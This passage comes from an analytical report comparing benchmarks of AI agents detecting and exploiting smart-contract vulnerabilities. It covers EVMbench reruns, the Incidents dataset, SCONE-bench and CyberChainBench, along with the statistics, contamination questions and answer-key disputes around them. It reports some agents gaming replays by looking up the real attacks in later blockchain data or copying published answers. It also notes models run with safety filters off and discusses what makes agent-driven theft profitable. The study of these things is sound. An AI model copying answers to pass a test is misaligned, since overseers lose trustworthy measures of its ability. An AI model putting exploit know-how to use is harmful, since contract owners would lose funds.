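The most informative scores for newer models come from a September 2026 study by Gao and colleagues. They ran detect mode on the original 120 flaws with four models released in April and May, each at its strongest reasoning setting, and also measured precision.

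| Model and scaffold | Detect score | Precision | Detect award | Detect score with audit skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 65.8% | 28.8% | $108,241 | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 51.7% | 20.1% | $57,568 | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Antigravity | 39.2% | 27.6% | $39,183 | 41.7% |
| GLM-5.1, OpenCode | 30.0% | 12.1% | $7,250 | 34.2% |

GPT-5.5 came out about eleven weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 and beat its release score by 20 percentage points. GPT-5.5's award was nearly three times as large, so it found more of the valuable flaws that Opus 4.6 had missed. These models had more opportunity than their predecessors to see the old audit reports in training, which could explain some of the gain.

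The precision figures are low. GPT-5.5 reported 274 flaws across the 40 audits, about seven per codebase, and 79 of them matched the answer key. Some of the other 195 may be real, so its 28.8% precision is a minimum. False alarms matter less to an attacker than to an auditor, because an attacker can test leads in a private simulation and lose only time and computing power on the false ones.

The last column of the table shows the effect of "skills", folders of written instructions that an agent can open when it judges them useful. Gao and colleagues collected 83 skills for contract auditing from public sources and gave agents access to them without telling the agents to use them. The skills contain checklists, rules of thumb and procedures, so they are more like a textbook than like the hints in OpenAI's experiment. GPT-5.5 opened at least one in every audit and found 18 more flaws. Twelve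 of the 83 skills include case studies or collections of past incidents, so some of the extra flaws may have resembled ones described there.

Claude Opus 4.8 found two more flaws when skills were available, although it never opened one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a cheaper open model, did not use the skills in Claude Code and found three fewer flaws when they were available. These differences are probably variation between runs, so they show roughly how much a detect score can change by chance. GPT-5.5's gain is much too large to explain this way.

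The DeepSeek experiment also separates the model's effect from the scaffold's. Without skills, DeepSeek found 32 flaws when run in Claude Code and 34 when run in either Codex CLI or OpenCode. The gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 is far larger, at 43 flaws, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the scaffold.

If finding flaws is the main limit on attackers' agents, the rise from 45.6% to 65.8% suggests that newer models would also be better at exploiting them. But nobody appears to have published EVMbench exploit scores for these four models. Detect scores are a poor substitute because the exploit set is smaller, the grading is different, and an agent that writes a good report still has to carry out the theft.

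## Repeat runs and a review of the answer key

OpenAI and Paradigm produced EVMbench's release scores themselves. Within three weeks of the release, outsiders had checked two parts of their work. Peng, Wu and Zhou reran the tests between 28 February and 8 March 2026, and OpenZeppelin examined some of the flaws listed in the answer key.

### A new leader in exploit mode

Peng and colleagues kept EVMbench's tasks, sandboxes and graders but tested more agents. They ran 26 configurations (combinations of model, scaffold and settings) in detect mode and 15 in exploit mode. They skipped patch mode because OpenAI's hint experiments suggested that most of its difficulty lies in finding the flaw.

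The best detect score hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6 led again, finding 57 of the 120 flaws (47.5%), compared with 45.6% at release. Nethermind also reports 47% for the same model. Gemini's position changed because the new runs added Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 35.0%. The only Gemini model OpenAI had tested was its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, which came last in the new runs with 16.7%.

The exploit results looked very different from OpenAI's:

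| Model and scaffold | Runs | Exploit score | Points out of 24 | Tasks fully solved, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 1 | 61.1% | 14.67 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 1 | 58.3% | 14.00 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex CLI | 4 | 41.4–49.7% | 9.94–11.93 | 6–8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, OpenCode | 1 | 45.8% | 11.00 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2, Codex CLI | 4 | 16.7–37.5% | 4.00–9.00 | 3–6 |
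| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 1 | 36.1% | 8.67 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenCode | 2 | 20.8–32.0% | 5.00–7.67 | 3–4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 1 | 29.2% | 7.00 | 5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out the day before EVMbench, took first place. GPT-5.3-Codex had led at release with 72.2%, but here it scored between 41% and 50%, depending on its reasoning effort setting, which controls how much it may reason before responding. Models that were better at finding flaws were not reliably better at exploiting them. For example, Gemini 3 Pro was last in detect mode but tied for fourth in exploit mode.

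The fall in GPT-5.3-Codex's score is probably too large and too consistent to be ordinary variation between runs. Both tests used the same 24 flaws, but the model's best new result was more than five points below OpenAI's 17.33. GPT-5.2 dropped from 15 points to 9 at most. The setup probably differed, and two of the limitations that Peng and colleagues list could explain the drop. They reached every model through OpenRouter, a third-party service, rather than directly through the companies. They cite research in which some such services supplied models that differed from the ones advertised, and they cannot rule this out for OpenRouter. Each task also had a time limit, so some agents may have failed because they ran out of time.

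Neither explanation is fully satisfying. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the same service and matched its release score in detect mode, so a problem with the service would have to be specific to OpenAI's models or to exploit mode. OpenAI may also have been better at configuring its own models and scaffold.

The higher score still counts when judging what an attacker could do, because OpenAI's grader confirmed that the funds had moved. The lower scores better indicate what an outside team gets when it sets up the same model itself.

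Two of the three authors have ties to BlockSec, a blockchain security firm. Zhou co-founded it, according to The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026), and another did the work as an intern there. The study recommends that security firms track attacks and feed what they learn to AI agents, and it cites BlockSec's incident records as an example. These ties matter more for the advice than for the scores, because the team published its data and scripts, and its best detect score is slightly more favourable to AI than OpenAI's.

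### What 24 flaws can show

Even a perfectly run test on 24 flaws gives only an estimate of how an agent would do on other flaws of the same kind. Suppose that the agent has the same chance p of exploiting each flaw, and that the results are independent. The standard error of its score on n flaws is then

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and about 95% of such scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. For GPT-5.3-Codex's release score of 72%, the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28/24), or about 0.092. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 18 percentage points either way, so the plausible range runs from 54% to 90%.

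The results are not fully independent, because the 24 flaws belong to only 16 tasks. An agent that misunderstands a project may fail on all of its flaws. If each task counted as one observation, the margin of error would be about 22 points. Partial credit narrows the margin slightly, since fractional scores vary less than all-or-nothing ones.

The same formula gives GPT-5's 31.9% a margin of 19 points. The reported gap between the two models is 40 points, with a margin of about 26, which puts it between roughly 14 and 66 points. That range would stay above zero even with 16 observations instead of 24. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than these margins imply, because both models faced the same flaws, and an unusually easy or hard set would have moved both scores. Chance in the choice of flaws is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, though the size of the rise is quite uncertain.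 The 10-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex also has a margin of about 26 points, so chance could easily account for it.

Peng and colleagues did not test GPT-5, so their study neither confirms nor refutes the rise that OpenAI reported. Subtracting OpenAI's score for GPT-5 from their score for GPT-5.3-Codex would be a mistake, since GPT-5 might also have done worse in their setup. Their comparisons between neighbouring versions are more useful:

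- All four GPT-5.3-Codex runs beat all four GPT-5.2 runs, though the closest pair was 9.94 points against 9.00.
- Claude Sonnet went from 7.00 points to 14.67 between versions 4.5 and 4.6, which came out less than five months apart.
- Claude Opus went from 8.67 points to 14.00 between versions released about ten weeks apart.
- Gemini went backwards, from 11.00 points to 7.67 at best.

Models from two companies improved, which makes OpenAI's claim of rapid progress more credible, even though each comparison has a wide margin of error. The ranking of the models is much less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat GPT-5.3-Codex's best run by less than three points, so the new results don't establish that Claude is the stronger attacker, and OpenAI's results didn't establish the opposite.

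Detect scores are steadier because they cover 120 flaws. Gao and colleagues calculated intervals by bootstrapping, drawing thousands of random samples from the results to see how much the score changes. One configuration scored 28.3%, with a 95% interval of 20.8% to 36.7%.

They also ran GPT-5.5 three times under identical settings, and it found 79, 79 and 78 flaws. The flaws from the first run carried 49.7% of the available prize money and those from the second carried 64.3%, so the two sets of 79 cannot have been the same. An attacker or auditor who pooled the reports from several runs would find more than 79 flaws, but would also have more false alarms to check.

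### Reasoning effort and scaffolds

Peng and colleagues ran most configurations only once, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a setting from luck. Their results for reasoning effort illustrate the problem. All of these runs used Codex CLI:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2, detect | GPT-5.2, exploit | GPT-5.3-Codex, detect | GPT-5.3-Codex, exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24.2% | 37.5% | 27.5% | 41.7% |
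| Medium | 25.8% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 49.7% |
| High | 28.3% | 23.6% | 22.5% | 41.4% |
| Extra high | 28.3% | 29.2% | 25.0% | 45.8% |

The scores don't rise or fall consistently with reasoning effort, and chance is a simpler explanation for this than Peng and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-5.2 may overthink simple attacks when given more effort. GPT-5.2 did best on exploit at its lowest effort setting, but if extra reasoning did harm, its scores should keep falling as effort rises. It did worst at medium and improved at each of the next two settings. GPT-5.3-Codex did best on exploit at medium, the setting where it did worst on detect.

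Letting GPT-5.3-Codex work as several agents at once made no clear difference either. Across the four effort settings, it found an average of 28 flaws with several agents and 29 with one.

The evidence on scaffolds is a little stronger. The team ran Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the last at four effort levels, in OpenCode and in the scaffold made by each model's developer. Scores were higher in OpenCode in five of the six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, and 1.7 points lower in the other. The largest gains amounted to six flaws each. Claude Opus 4.5 had one of these gains despite running out of time on more tasks in OpenCode than in Claude Code.

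If scaffolds made no difference, OpenCode would win at least five of the six comparisons about 11% of the time, the same as the chance of getting at least five heads in six coin tosses. Four of the comparisons involve the same model, so they may share that model's quirks. Gao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in three scaffolds and found a difference of only two flaws. A modest scaffold effect is plausible. In the middle of the detect table, where one or two flaws often separate neighbours, five points can move a configuration several places. An effect of that size could not close the gap between Claude Opus 4.6, which found 57 flaws, and GPT-5.3-Codex, which never found more than 35.

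All six comparisons were in detect mode. Scaffolds might matter more for exploits, where an agent can try transactions and learn from failures. Yukseloglu told Bankless that giving an agent an environment to test against led it to think longer and get better results, "even if it barely uses it".

### How reliable the judge is

Detect scores also depend on GPT-5, which grades the reports. According to Nethermind, two descriptions match only if they involve the same underlying flaw in the same path through the code and the same fix would repair both.

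Peng and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex the altered reports on which GPT-5 had made seven mistakes. The newer models made two mistakes each. All three judges shared one mistake. The researchers attribute it to the test because the altered report still resembled the real flaw too closely.

Errors this rare can reorder closely matched agents, but they cannot explain a lead as large as Claude Opus 4.6's.

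Even a reliable judge gives the wrong mark if the answer key is wrong, because it compares the agent's answer with the auditors' findings without checking whether the auditors were right.

### Four disputed flaws

OpenZeppelin (2026) published its review on 2 March. It concentrated on audits from after August 2025, since the models were least likely to have seen those in training. Among them it found four supposedly high-severity flaws, all in Tempo contracts, that in its view nobody can exploit. In general terms, it says that the attacks fail for these reasons:

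- **Repeated withdrawal.** The entry describes an attacker who starts a new withdrawal before the contract has finished recording the last one. Every withdrawal still reduces the attacker's balance, however, and if the total exceeds that balance, the whole transaction fails.
- **Reused signature.** A signed payment approval supposedly works a second time on another network. The signature is tied to one network, so the contract on the other network rejects it.
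- **Subtraction below zero.** In older versions of Solidity, a number that dropped below zero could wrap round and become enormous. The version used here cancels the transaction instead.
- **Double refund.** An attacker supposedly cancels one order twice and collects two refunds. The first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract refuses to cancel an order that has none.

These claims are about how the code runs, so anyone with the code can check them. If OpenZeppelin is right, there are four places in detect mode where an agent earns a point only by reporting a vulnerability that doesn't exist.

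Removing the four disputed entries has little effect on the overall scores. Claude Opus 4.6 found 57 of 120 flaws in the repeat run, or 47.5%. Without those entries, it would score 53 out of 116, or 45.7%, if it had reported all four, and 57 out of 116, or 49.1%, if it had reported none. OpenZeppelin says that four errors are enough to reorder a leaderboard. This is true in the middle of the table, where scores are close, but Claude Opus 4.6 would stay first even if it lost all four points and the runner-up lost none.

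The review gives even less reason to doubt the exploit scores. Each exploit task comes with a worked solution, which nobody can write for an attack that fails. If one of the four had been in the exploit set anyway, no agent could have earned the point honestly, and the scores would be too low.

OpenZeppelin checked only part of the dataset and warns that other errors may remain. It attributes the errors to disputes over public security data and the data's uneven quality, and argues that experts should review contest findings before they go into a benchmark. But OpenAI says that the Tempo tasks came from that blockchain's own security auditing, whereas contest findings have already been through a judge. The error rate among the Tempo flaws may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate in the rest of the answer key.

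OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells audits in which, it says, at least two researchers inspect every line of code, and its review ends by promoting its work on AI security. One of the disputed entries also concerns a contract that relies on OpenZeppelin's signature code. These ties are a reason to be more cautious about its broader conclusion that human experts remain essential, though they don't make its technical objections wrong.

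Neither OpenAI nor Paradigm appears to have replied publicly to the review. OpenAI later removed three flaws, but that probably doesn't fully address it. Judging by the revised exploit scores, GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have fully exploited one of the three, emptying a contract. Unless the grader awarded that point by mistake, the flaw is very unlikely to be one of the four that OpenZeppelin said could never be exploited. If so, at most two of the removed flaws were among those four, and at least two of the disputed entries are still on the answer key.

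### Whether the models had seen the answers

OpenZeppelin's other objection is contamination. A model's training data contains little or nothing from after its training cutoff, which OpenZeppelin gives as May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. Most of EVMbench's contests had ended by those dates. Contest reports often include a proof of concept, so a model that has memorized a report could have an advantage in exploit mode as well as in detect mode.

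*OpenAnt* (2026), a paper about an AI system for finding software flaws, cites studies in which models scored much higher on test items that had leaked into their training data than on unseen ones.

Yukseloglu told Bankless that the benchmark's makers had avoided this by starting "past the knowledge cutoff", but the interview doesn't make clear which model's cutoff this was. If OpenZeppelin's dates are right, it cannot have been that of the best-scoring models, because the labels on EVMbench's tasks go back to January 2024.

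Overlapping dates do not prove memorisation, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of it. Their results for individual tasks are mixed. All 26 configurations scored on one task from March 2024. But three other tasks from 2024 had average detection rates of 4%, even though their reports had been public for well over a year, so the models cannot reproduce every old report on demand.

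The one task on which every configuration scored zero dates from October 2025, after the cutoffs that OpenZeppelin lists. This is consistent with contamination, but a single task is weak evidence, and Peng and colleagues attribute the failure to the unusually abstract reasoning that the task's two flaws require.

EVMbench has too few new tasks to check for memorisation by comparing agents' scores on old and new ones. Only about four of its 40 code collections date from August 2025 or later. The four flaws that OpenZeppelin disputes are also in this recent material, so the answer key is most doubtful for the tasks that models are least likely to have memorised.

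Contamination could also have inflated the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex. A newer model usually has a later training cutoff, so its training data may include reports that were missing from its predecessor's. Repeat runs on the same tasks would reproduce that advantage. To remove it, Peng and colleagues also tested agents on 22 contracts that thieves attacked after mid-February 2026.

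## Tests on contracts that were really attacked

Replaying a real theft is a more realistic test than EVMbench. Researchers fork the blockchain from a point just before the attack, when the vulnerable contract still held its funds, and test whether an agent can take them. Two teams have published results that seem to conflict. Agents failed in all 110 attempts on the Incidents dataset, which Peng, Wu and Zhou built for their re-evaluation of EVMbench, but agents exploited more than half of the recent cases on SCONE-bench.

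### The Incidents dataset

Peng and colleagues collected 22 attacks that took place after mid-February 2026 from BlockSec's public archive and the website ClaraHacks. Each attack exploited a single serious logic flaw and caused a confirmed loss on a live blockchain. The contract's source code had to be public or recoverable, and the attack had to be reproducible in an isolated environment.

In detect mode, Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 13 of 20 incidents, or 65%. GPT-5.3-Codex at high reasoning effort found it in 13 of 22, or 59%. The totals differ because some runs timed out or could not be graded. If Opus had missed the flaw in its two ungraded incidents, the models would have tied, so its higher percentage doesn't show that it did better.

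Both models did better on these incidents than on EVMbench's own tasks, where the same team measured 47.5% for Opus 4.6 and 22.5% for GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort. The comparison is loose because each incident has only one flaw to find, while an EVMbench codebase has three on average. Still, the results are good evidence that these models can find serious flaws without having seen the answers in training.

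Some incidents were much harder than others. All or nearly all of the eight agents found the flaw in six incidents, only one agent found it in another five, and none found it in four. The hard cases typically involved several contracts interacting, or assumptions about an outside service the contract relied on.

For the exploit test, the team used five agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model GLM-5. Each agent had six hours per incident on a fork of the chain taken one block before the real attack. The agents could query the chain and test their attack programs against the fork. They received no hints, had to obtain any tokens the attack required, and had to finish with a net profit. None of the 110 attempts made a net profit.

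Agents spent most of their time reading code and querying the chain without settling on a plan. Some gave up after repeated failed transactions. Others did not understand how the target depended on other contracts, or could not combine all the steps of an attack. The best agent in the same study scored 61.1% on EVMbench's exploit tasks, but that score includes partial credit, which the Incidents test did not give.

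### What zero successes can establish

Zero successes do not mean that the chance of success is zero. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance that it fails every time is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If p were any higher, at least one success would have been more than 95% likely. The bound depends on how many independent trials there were:

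- With the 22 incidents as the trials, it is 12.7%.
- With all 110 agent-incident pairs as the trials, it is 2.7%.

The 13% figure is safer because all five agents faced the same incidents. If one agent fails on an incident, the others are likely to fail too, so 110 attempts on 22 incidents are less informative than attempts on 110 separate incidents. The 13% figure means that, if the 22 incidents are typical of such attacks, the five agents, with one attempt each, would together exploit at most about one vulnerable contract in eight, which would still earn a thief a good income.

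The calculation also assumes that nothing in the setup made every agent fail. This is a real concern because the agents scored zero, failing even on the six incidents with easily found flaws. The same team also got much lower scores for OpenAI's models on EVMbench's own exploit tasks than OpenAI did.

### SCONE-bench

Xiao and colleagues published SCONE-bench in December 2025, two months before EVMbench. Its 405 contracts come from DeFiHackLabs, a public archive that reproduces past attacks as working programs. The team removed thefts that an agent working on code could not have carried out, such as those that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people.

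The agent receives the contract's source code, token balances, stored values and market data. It starts with 1,000,000 units of the blockchain's own currency, ether or BNB, and must finish with at least 0.1 more. A model gets eight attempts per contract, each lasting up to 60 minutes, and only the best one counts.

Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Many of these attacks were public knowledge before the models' training ended, so the total is weak evidence of skill. The 34 contracts that thieves attacked after 1 March 2025 provide better evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these (56%), for up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, agents could exploit only 2% of the post-cutoff cases.

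The 56% figure combines results from three models with eight attempts each, so a contract counts as exploited if any of the 24 attempts succeeded. Opus 4.5 had the best result of any single model. It exploited 13 of the 20 contracts attacked after 1 June 2025 (65%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points) and took $3.7 million.

These counts depend heavily on the training cutoff. The Block's *AI agents pose immediate threat to smart contract security, Anthropic says* reported an earlier version of the result, in which agents exploited 17 of 34 contracts for $4.5 million. Anthropic's page now gives Opus 4.5 a cutoff of June 2025. Moving the cutoff by three months removes 14 of the 34 cases, which shows how few clean test cases a new model has.

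### Scanning contracts with no known flaws

Xiao and colleagues wanted to estimate what it would cost a thief to search contracts that may have no flaws. They started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed between April and October 2025 on Binance Smart Chain, a blockchain that also runs the EVM. They kept those that issued a standard kind of token, had traded in September, had public source code and had at least $1,000 available for trading. This left 2,849 contracts, none with a known flaw.

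Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each made one attempt on every contract in simulation. Both found the same two new flaws, worth $3,694 together. The costs are for GPT-5, the cheaper model:

| | Whole scan | Per flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3,694 | $1,847 |
| Cost of running the model | $3,476 | $1,738 |
| Net | $218 | $109 |

Both flaws were real. An anonymous hacker rescued the money exposed by the more valuable one and returned it to its owners. A thief independently used the other to steal about $1,000, four days after the agents found it.

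The scan is stronger evidence that agents can find and exploit new flaws than that they can do so profitably. The more valuable flaw accounted for about $2,500 of the revenue, and without it the scan would have lost roughly $2,300. Two flaws are also too few to estimate how many such a scan would find on average. Even if the average is two, a Poisson distribution implies that about 40% of scans would find one or none. The cost covers only model fees, at $1.22 per contract, and not the labour of building the agent or cashing out stolen tokens.

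Other factors suggest that the margin would improve. Most of the cost came from contracts where the agent found nothing, and a thief could filter out more of them in advance. The timing was also unlucky, because the more valuable flaw would have yielded nearly $19,000 at its peak in June. Models are becoming more efficient too. Over four generations of Claude, the median number of tokens (the units of text for which AI companies charge) needed for a successful exploit fell by 70%. A whole scan wouldn't necessarily cost 70% less, since the figure covers only successful exploits. But a scan that breaks even with GPT-5, released in August 2025, could plausibly become profitable with modest improvements.

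### The May 2026 update

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported results for Anthropic's models on 12 newer cases, all of which came to light after 1 January 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models tested. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model.

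Mythos Preview was the only model that exploited every case. No other model succeeded against a project called Makina, and only Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded against another called Truebit. Each model again had eight attempts per contract.

Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts within eight attempts, but its success rate on similar contracts could be as low as 78%. The same formula, applied to failures instead of successes, gives a 95% upper bound of 22% on the failure rate, assuming that the 12 cases are independent and typical. The result also comes from the company that makes the model.

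In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, an outside research group, combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The index includes SCONE-bench, but it appears to compare Mythos Preview's perfect score on the 12 newer cases with older models' success rates on the full set of 405, which somewhat favors Mythos Preview. However, Mythos Preview also leads on other exploit benchmarks, so its lead doesn't depend on this comparison alone.

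### Why the two tests disagree

Chance cannot explain the gap between the Incidents dataset and SCONE-bench. If the agents in the Incidents test had succeeded 65% of the time, as Opus 4.5 did on SCONE-bench, the probability of failing on all 22 incidents would have been less than one in a billion. The tests differ in several ways:

| | Incidents dataset | SCONE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting funds | Agent must obtain the tokens it needs | 1,000,000 ether or BNB |
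| Information | Access to the fork, no hints | Source code, balances, stored values and market data supplied |
| Attempts per contract | 1 | 8, best one counts |
| Time limit | 6 hours | 1 hour per attempt |
| Success | Any net profit | Gain of at least 0.1 ether or BNB |
| Cases | 22 attacks after mid-February 2026 | 405 attacks from 2020 to 2025, then 12 newer ones |

The differences in time limits and required profit explain little. Agents in the Incidents test had more time per attempt, but SCONE-bench's eight one-hour attempts add up to a broadly similar total. Both tests require the agent to make a profit, and SCONE-bench sets the higher minimum.

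Newer models cannot explain the original disagreement either, because Peng and colleagues used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are more recent than the December study's Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Better models help explain the May result, since Mythos Preview succeeded where older Claude models failed under the same rules.

The number of attempts could matter a lot. Zero successes in 22 incidents is consistent with a success rate of up to 12.7% per attempt. At that rate, an agent would succeed at least once in eight independent attempts about 66% of the time, which is almost exactly Opus 4.5's success rate on SCONE-bench. But this calculation uses the highest rate consistent with the results and assumes that attempts on the same contract are independent. Xiao and colleagues also found that extra attempts helped recent models less than older ones. Repeated attempts therefore probably account for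 only part of the gap.

Many attacks briefly need a large sum of money. A thief without one can often use a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. SCONE-bench's agents could skip that step because they started with a million ether, worth billions of dollars in 2025. Peng and colleagues list arranging such loans among the things their agents could not combine into a working attack.

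SCONE-bench also gives its agents information that agents in the Incidents test had to look up, and a tool that finds the best way to exchange one token for another. This was probably a large advantage, because agents in the Incidents test spent most of their time reading and querying.

The choice of cases may also have contributed. Both teams selected attacks they could reproduce in a sandbox, but nobody appears to have run one team's cases under the other's rules, so the effect of that choice is hard to judge. Without that experiment, the most plausible explanation is a combination of funds, information and attempts.

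The two tests therefore indicate the risk from different kinds of attacker. The Incidents test is closer to what an inexperienced thief would get by giving an agent a contract's address and leaving it to work, while SCONE-bench is closer to what a skilled attacker would get with good tools they had built, access to money and repeated runs of the agent.

### Later replays

In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in crypto, tested how much an agent's success depends on the information it is given. All 20 cases were attacks on Ethereum contracts in which the thief manipulated a price that the contract relied on. The agent, GPT-5.4 in Codex, succeeded if it made a profit of more than $100.

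The agent succeeded in 10 of the 20 cases (50%) at first, but Park and Gleason found that it had been looking up the real attacks in later blockchain data. When they cut off that access, it succeeded in two (10%). They then wrote instructions containing general patterns and procedures, based on an analysis of all 20 attacks, and the same model succeeded in 14 (70%).

The 10% result is compatible with the zero in the Incidents test, since an agent with a 10% chance per case would fail on all 22 incidents about one time in ten. But the 10% should not be taken as a general success rate, because price manipulation is harder to exploit than many other kinds of flaw.

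The profit threshold also changed the agent's behaviour. Park and Gleason originally asked for at least $10,000, and the agent sometimes stopped because it estimated that it could not make that much, even when the real thief had taken more than $1 million. When they lowered the threshold to $100, the agent persisted longer and succeeded more often. Some of its failures therefore came from underestimating the profit, and a thief could reduce them by changing the instructions.

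Replays are easy to compromise because the answer to every past theft is on the public blockchain. In *Beyond Copying*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) partly remedy this with a system that rebuilds attacked contracts so that the original attack fails but an adapted one still works. They applied it to 203 public cases and gave agents the published answers. Across detect, exploit and patch tasks, agents' average success rate was 10.9 percentage points lower on the altered contracts than on versions that the original attack could still exploit. The share of tasks that agents solved by copying answers from the internet fell by 9.3 points.

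The experiment shows that replays can reward copying when agents have internet access. Testing only on attacks from after a model's training cutoff would not prevent copying, because an agent with internet access can look up a theft from last week. The experiment tested GLM, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma models, so it doesn't show how much the leading American models rely on copying.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the later tests. It is built from 541 past attacks on nine blockchains, 200 of which make up the exploit set. The agent has 30 minutes on a fork and can test its attack repeatedly in that time. Its score is the share of the real thief's profit it takes, capped at 100%. The team ran models with safety filters off where possible.

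GPT-5.5 had the best exploit score, at 43.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 43.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 42.3%. An attempt by GPT-5.5 cost $2.39 on average. These scores fall between the extremes of the Incidents dataset and SCONE-bench, but Huang and colleagues gave the agents substantial help by telling them the general kind of flaw in the contract and the function that contained it.

The results also give some indication of contamination. Opus 4.7 scored 44.9% on exploits from before 2025 and 38.8% on later ones. Its detect score fell much further, from 36.3% to 20.9%, possibly because public reports help a model recognise a flaw more than they help it write a working attack. The real effect may be larger, because Huang and colleagues treat every attack from 2025 onwards as later than the models' training cutoffs. Cheng and colleagues, whose tests included Opus 4.7, give January 2026 as the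 latest cutoff among their models. Some of the attacks counted as unseen could therefore have been in the training data.

### Whether finding the flaw is the hard part

EVMbench concludes from its hint experiments that finding flaws is the main bottleneck. Peng and colleagues say their results directly contradict this, because the best agent found 65% of the flaws but no agent exploited any.

The detect and exploit results differ sharply, but they come from separate runs, and an agent that describes a flaw correctly in one run may miss it in another. GPT-5 also marked the reports by comparing descriptions, and an agent can recognise a weakness without understanding it well enough to attack it.

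The other two studies fill part of this gap. In Park and Gleason's experiment, the agent identified the flaw in every case that it failed to exploit, though its instructions had already told it to look for price manipulation. In CyberChainBench, the agents knew the kind of flaw and its location, yet the best took less than half of the available profit. By comparison, GPT-5.2, an older model, scored 76.4% on EVMbench's exploit tasks when it knew which mechanism was broken. The two benchmarks differ in scoring and time limits, but these results suggest that building the attack is much harder on a real chain than in EVMbench's simplified sandbox.

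Even so, finding a flaw and exploiting it can't be cleanly separated. Huang and colleagues report that agents typically worked through many steps without any profit, then took most of the money within a few more steps once they understood how to use the flaw. Much of the difficulty was in understanding the attack, a kind of discovery that an agent still has to make after reading a short description of the flaw.

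The makers' conclusion is therefore reasonable for EVMbench's own tasks but does not extend to deployed contracts. For the models available in early 2026, turning a known flaw into a profitable theft was often harder than finding the flaw, so GPT-5.3-Codex's 72.2% on EVMbench probably overstated what it could do alone against a live application.

Mythos Preview found and exploited the flaw in all 12 of its cases within eight attempts. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a major advance in developing exploits, but is unsure how much better it was at finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at that. If so, exploit development, which limited agents in the Incidents test, has improved most. Peng and colleagues' result of zero is for models from February 2026, and it would be a mistake to use it as an estimate for current ones.

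### Why a few thefts dominate the dollar totals

An exploit's revenue depends mostly on the contract's balance, so a few contracts with large balances can account for most of the total revenue. Of the 541 attacks in CyberChainBench, 539 have a confirmed profit, with a median of $49,000 and a mean of $2.1 million. One attack made $513 million, almost half of the $1.1 billion total.

SCONE-bench has the same problem on a smaller scale. Two of the 19 contracts that agents exploited after the March 2025 cutoff account for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 yielded roughly $370,000, averaging about $22,000 each. Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million from its 13 contracts, $3.5 million of it in one theft.

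Models can therefore rank very differently by money and by skill. These are results from CyberChainBench's exploit set:

| Model | Average share of the real thief's profit | Total taken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | $57.4 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.3% | $25.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | $45.5 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.6% | $44.7 million |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.9% | $35.0 million |

GPT-5.4 scored almost the same as GPT-5.5 on the first measure but took less than half as much money. GLM-5.1 took more than GPT-5.4 despite a much lower average. This is probably because some models succeeded on a few contracts that held a lot of money, where others failed.

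Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a few large thefts dominate their totals, but they prefer to measure in dollars because attackers care about money, not the number of flaws they exploit. That is a good reason to use dollars when estimating harm, and dollars also make sense for the scan of 2,849 contracts, which tested whether the revenue covered the cost. Epoch AI instead compares models' skill by the share of contracts they exploit.

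The same problem affects claims about how quickly agents are improving. Xiao and colleagues estimate that exploit revenue from recent cases doubled every 1.3 months over a year, rising from $5,000 to $4.6 million. Without the two richest contracts, the final figure would have been about $370,000, which is still a large increase but a much slower one. Cheng and colleagues report an even shorter doubling time of 0.7 months for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, based on only 12 contracts. With so few cases, one more success against a rich target can change the trend considerably.

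## Attacks and AI auditing on live blockchains

Real thefts in 2026 were as uneven in size as the simulated ones. TRM Labs, which traces stolen crypto, recorded 207 thefts in the first half of the year, its most in any six months (*H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High*, 2026). The median theft was about $219,000 and the mean was $4.7 million.

### What thieves stole in 2026

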